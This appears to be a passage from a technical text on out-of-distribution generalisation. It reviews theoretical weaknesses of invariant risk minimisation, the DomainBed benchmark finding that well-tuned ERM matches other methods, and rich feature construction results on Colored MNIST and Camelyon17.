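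For nonlinear models, more environments may not help unless they roughly cover the possible test environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features for inputs near the training data and all features for other inputs. A predictor using it behaves like the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a sufficiently distant test environment, the predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the environmental features' relationship to the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor gets nearly every input wrong.

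That theorem shows that a bad solution with almost no penalty exists, but not that training finds it. It resembles the argument that a large network can fit the training data and still label new emails arbitrarily. A preference for simpler representations might steer training away from the bad solution, but the robustness would then come from that preference rather than from the objective.

Kamath and colleagues found a more basic problem with the practical version, one that appears even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, each +1 or −1. The first represents shape and agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every environment. The second represents colour and agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

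| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, best single multiplier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. It uses colour more than ERM does. To see why the penalty allows this, let the prediction be a when both inputs are +1 and b when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. If colour disagrees with the label with probability β, then 1 is the best multiplier when

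(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so values of a and b that satisfy the equation in two environments satisfy it in all of them. Two such solutions are the intended one, a = b = 0.8, and a ≈ 0.956 with b ≈ 0.294. The second has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 with a large λ selects it.

Adding environments can't make the second solution violate the condition. It can only change which solution has the lower training loss, and that is the intended one only if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Full IRM rules out the second solution because, when both inputs are +1, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. A single multiplier doesn't detect this difference because errors for one kind of input can offset errors for another.

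This example is less damaging than it looks from the losses alone. ERM and both versions of IRM always predict the same sign as the shape input, so all three have 90% accuracy in every environment and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with the same probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM in a network that processed shape and colour separately, a design closer to the two-input problem.

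Finite samples also cause problems because relations estimated from them always differ slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues took an example with three environments in which the single-multiplier condition led to the right predictor, and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point. Only the constant zero predictor still satisfied the condition exactly. The strength λ therefore has to be large enough to matter but small enough to tolerate sampling error, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

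Even full IRM can choose badly when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant predictors, whose losses are 0.47 and 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second predictor, which has the higher worst-case loss. The loss can change even when the relation between features and label is stable, because the features may become less informative.

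### DomainBed

These failures would matter less if the methods worked on realistic data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on IRM, tested whether they do. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, uses DomainBed, a common set of datasets and tuning rules for *domain generalisation*, which means learning from several domains (also called environments) and predicting in a new one.

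DomainBed contained seven image datasets. The two artificial ones are Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with each domain rotated by a different angle. The others are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, whose domains include photographs, sketches and images from cameras in different places. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain.

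"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including IRM and group DRO with domains as groups. Of the other six, four are designed to make the distribution of features the same in every domain, one mixes pairs of images from different domains, and one simulates adapting to a new domain during training.

The tuning rules were as important as the datasets. Many earlier papers did not say how they had chosen settings such as λ, so some might have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule makes an assumption about the shift. They tried three:

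- Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- Leaving out each training domain in turn, and choosing the settings that do best on the omitted domains, assumes that the new domain comes from the same wider population of domains.
- Choosing by accuracy on images from the test domain requires data that a designer would not have. They limited this to 20 looks per algorithm, with no early stopping, and did not count it as a valid way to compare methods.

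The researchers tried 20 random settings of each algorithm for each test domain. They then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, data splits and initial weights, for a total of 45,900 networks.

They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matches the state of the art on all the datasets. On four of them, they also compared ERM's average accuracy with the best result they found in earlier papers.

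| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

This table does not isolate the effect of the training objective. DomainBed fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the photographic datasets, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18. It also cropped and flipped the training images and changed their colours. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every algorithm used the same networks and images. Still, the table suggests that some apparent progress in the field had been smaller than the gain from a better network and varied images.

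### Why ERM was hard to beat

One interpretation of the DomainBed results is that the alternatives were weak. The proofs about IRM support this, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their proofs to several later variants. Arjovsky and colleagues had already pointed out a different weakness in methods that match feature distributions. In the linear example, the distribution of the reliable input X₁ changes between sources, so a method that requires identical distributions would discard the feature it should keep.

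The datasets may also have given the alternatives little to improve on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the relation between an image and its label probably doesn't depend on the domain. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labeled a dog. Arjovsky and colleagues observe in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that if an available model makes no errors in any environment, it is also the best invariant predictor, so aiming for zero training error makes sense. Salaudeen and Koyejo's finding that correlations often persist in such benchmarks also supports this explanation. DomainBed is therefore good evidence about shifts in image style but weaker evidence about features whose relation to the label reverses.

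Another plausible cause is too little information about the shift. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home each have four domains, which leaves three for training. By the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, even a linear model is then guaranteed to avoid environmental features only if there are at most two of them. Group DRO has a similar problem. On Waterbirds, its groups include every combination of bird and background in the test, so the possible changes are specified in advance. In DomainBed, its groups are the training domains, and the hidden domain need not be a mixture of them, so its lack of a clear advantage there is compatible with its success on Waterbirds.

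More than one of these explanations could be true, but they imply different remedies. Better optimisation would help only if the objectives were sound and training failed to minimise them.

### Rich feature construction

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested the optimisation explanation on Colored MNIST. They trained networks with nine methods designed for OOD robustness, including IRMv1, and chose the settings using test accuracy. All nine methods failed at every penalty strength tried when training started from random weights. Starting from a network already trained by ERM helped, but the best amount of ERM training varied between methods, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. No method matched a network trained on images without colour.

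They then started from the correct solution, a network trained without colour, and continued training it with six of the methods at their largest penalties. Test accuracy fell as the networks drifted back towards using colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalties are too strong to optimise reliably and too weak to enforce the intended condition. They acknowledge that the drift might instead come from unintended solutions of the kind Kamath and colleagues found, in which case a better optimiser would not help.

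*Rich feature construction* separates finding features from choosing between them. It first trains a network by ERM, then divides the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. The next network minimises the larger of its losses on these two groups. If the first network relied on colour, colour matches the label in one group but not in the other, so the second network has to find another feature. After a chosen number of rounds, a final network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones from one shared set of features.

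This procedure forms groups from a network's mistakes and applies the group DRO objective to them, so it finds the features without group or environment labels. Methods such as IRMv1 still need environment labels to choose among those features.

The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST and on Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals. In the "rich features" columns, each method trained only the last layer, on frozen features from two rounds. For IRMv1 and vREx (which penalises differences in loss between environments), the "usual start" is a network first trained by ERM. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST using test data and those for Camelyon17 using held-out images from the training hospitals.

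| Objective | Colored MNIST, usual start | Colored MNIST, rich features | Camelyon17, usual start | Camelyon17, rich features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.3% | 35.6% | 66.6% | 78.2% |
| IRMv1 | 68.9% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 78.0% |
| vREx | 69.3% | 69.9% | 69.1% | 77.9% |

On Camelyon17, richer features raised accuracy by about 9 to 12 points and cut ERM's standard deviation across five runs from 9.8 points to 2.6. With these features, the choice of objective made no difference, because ERM already made good use of them. The objective did matter on Colored MNIST, where ERM still failed with rich features because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

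The method's results also depend on the number of rounds. With a third round on Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy on the frozen features fell from 78.2% to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the third round found weaker features, and that the final network then had to fit more features into a representation of the same size.

Some competing methods assume that the easiest feature to learn is spurious and that the second easiest is the right one. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, called PI, on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicted the training labels better than colour. PI's accuracy fell from 70.9% on the original version to 51.0% on the new one, where ERM with rich features scored 71.7% and vREx scored 84.0%. PI's earlier success therefore depended on an assumption that the designers of Colored MNIST had built into the data.

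These comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used image networks that are small by current standards, so they do not show whether any objective reliably beats ERM for today's large pretrained models. Pretraining on broad data may already supply many of the features that Zhang and colleagues had to construct. If so, different objectives should often perform about equally, as they did on Camelyon17. An exception would be fine-tuning data in which a spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature, as colour does in Colored MNIST. A designer would then still need group labels, several informative environments or some other knowledge of the shift to make the model rely on the core feature.
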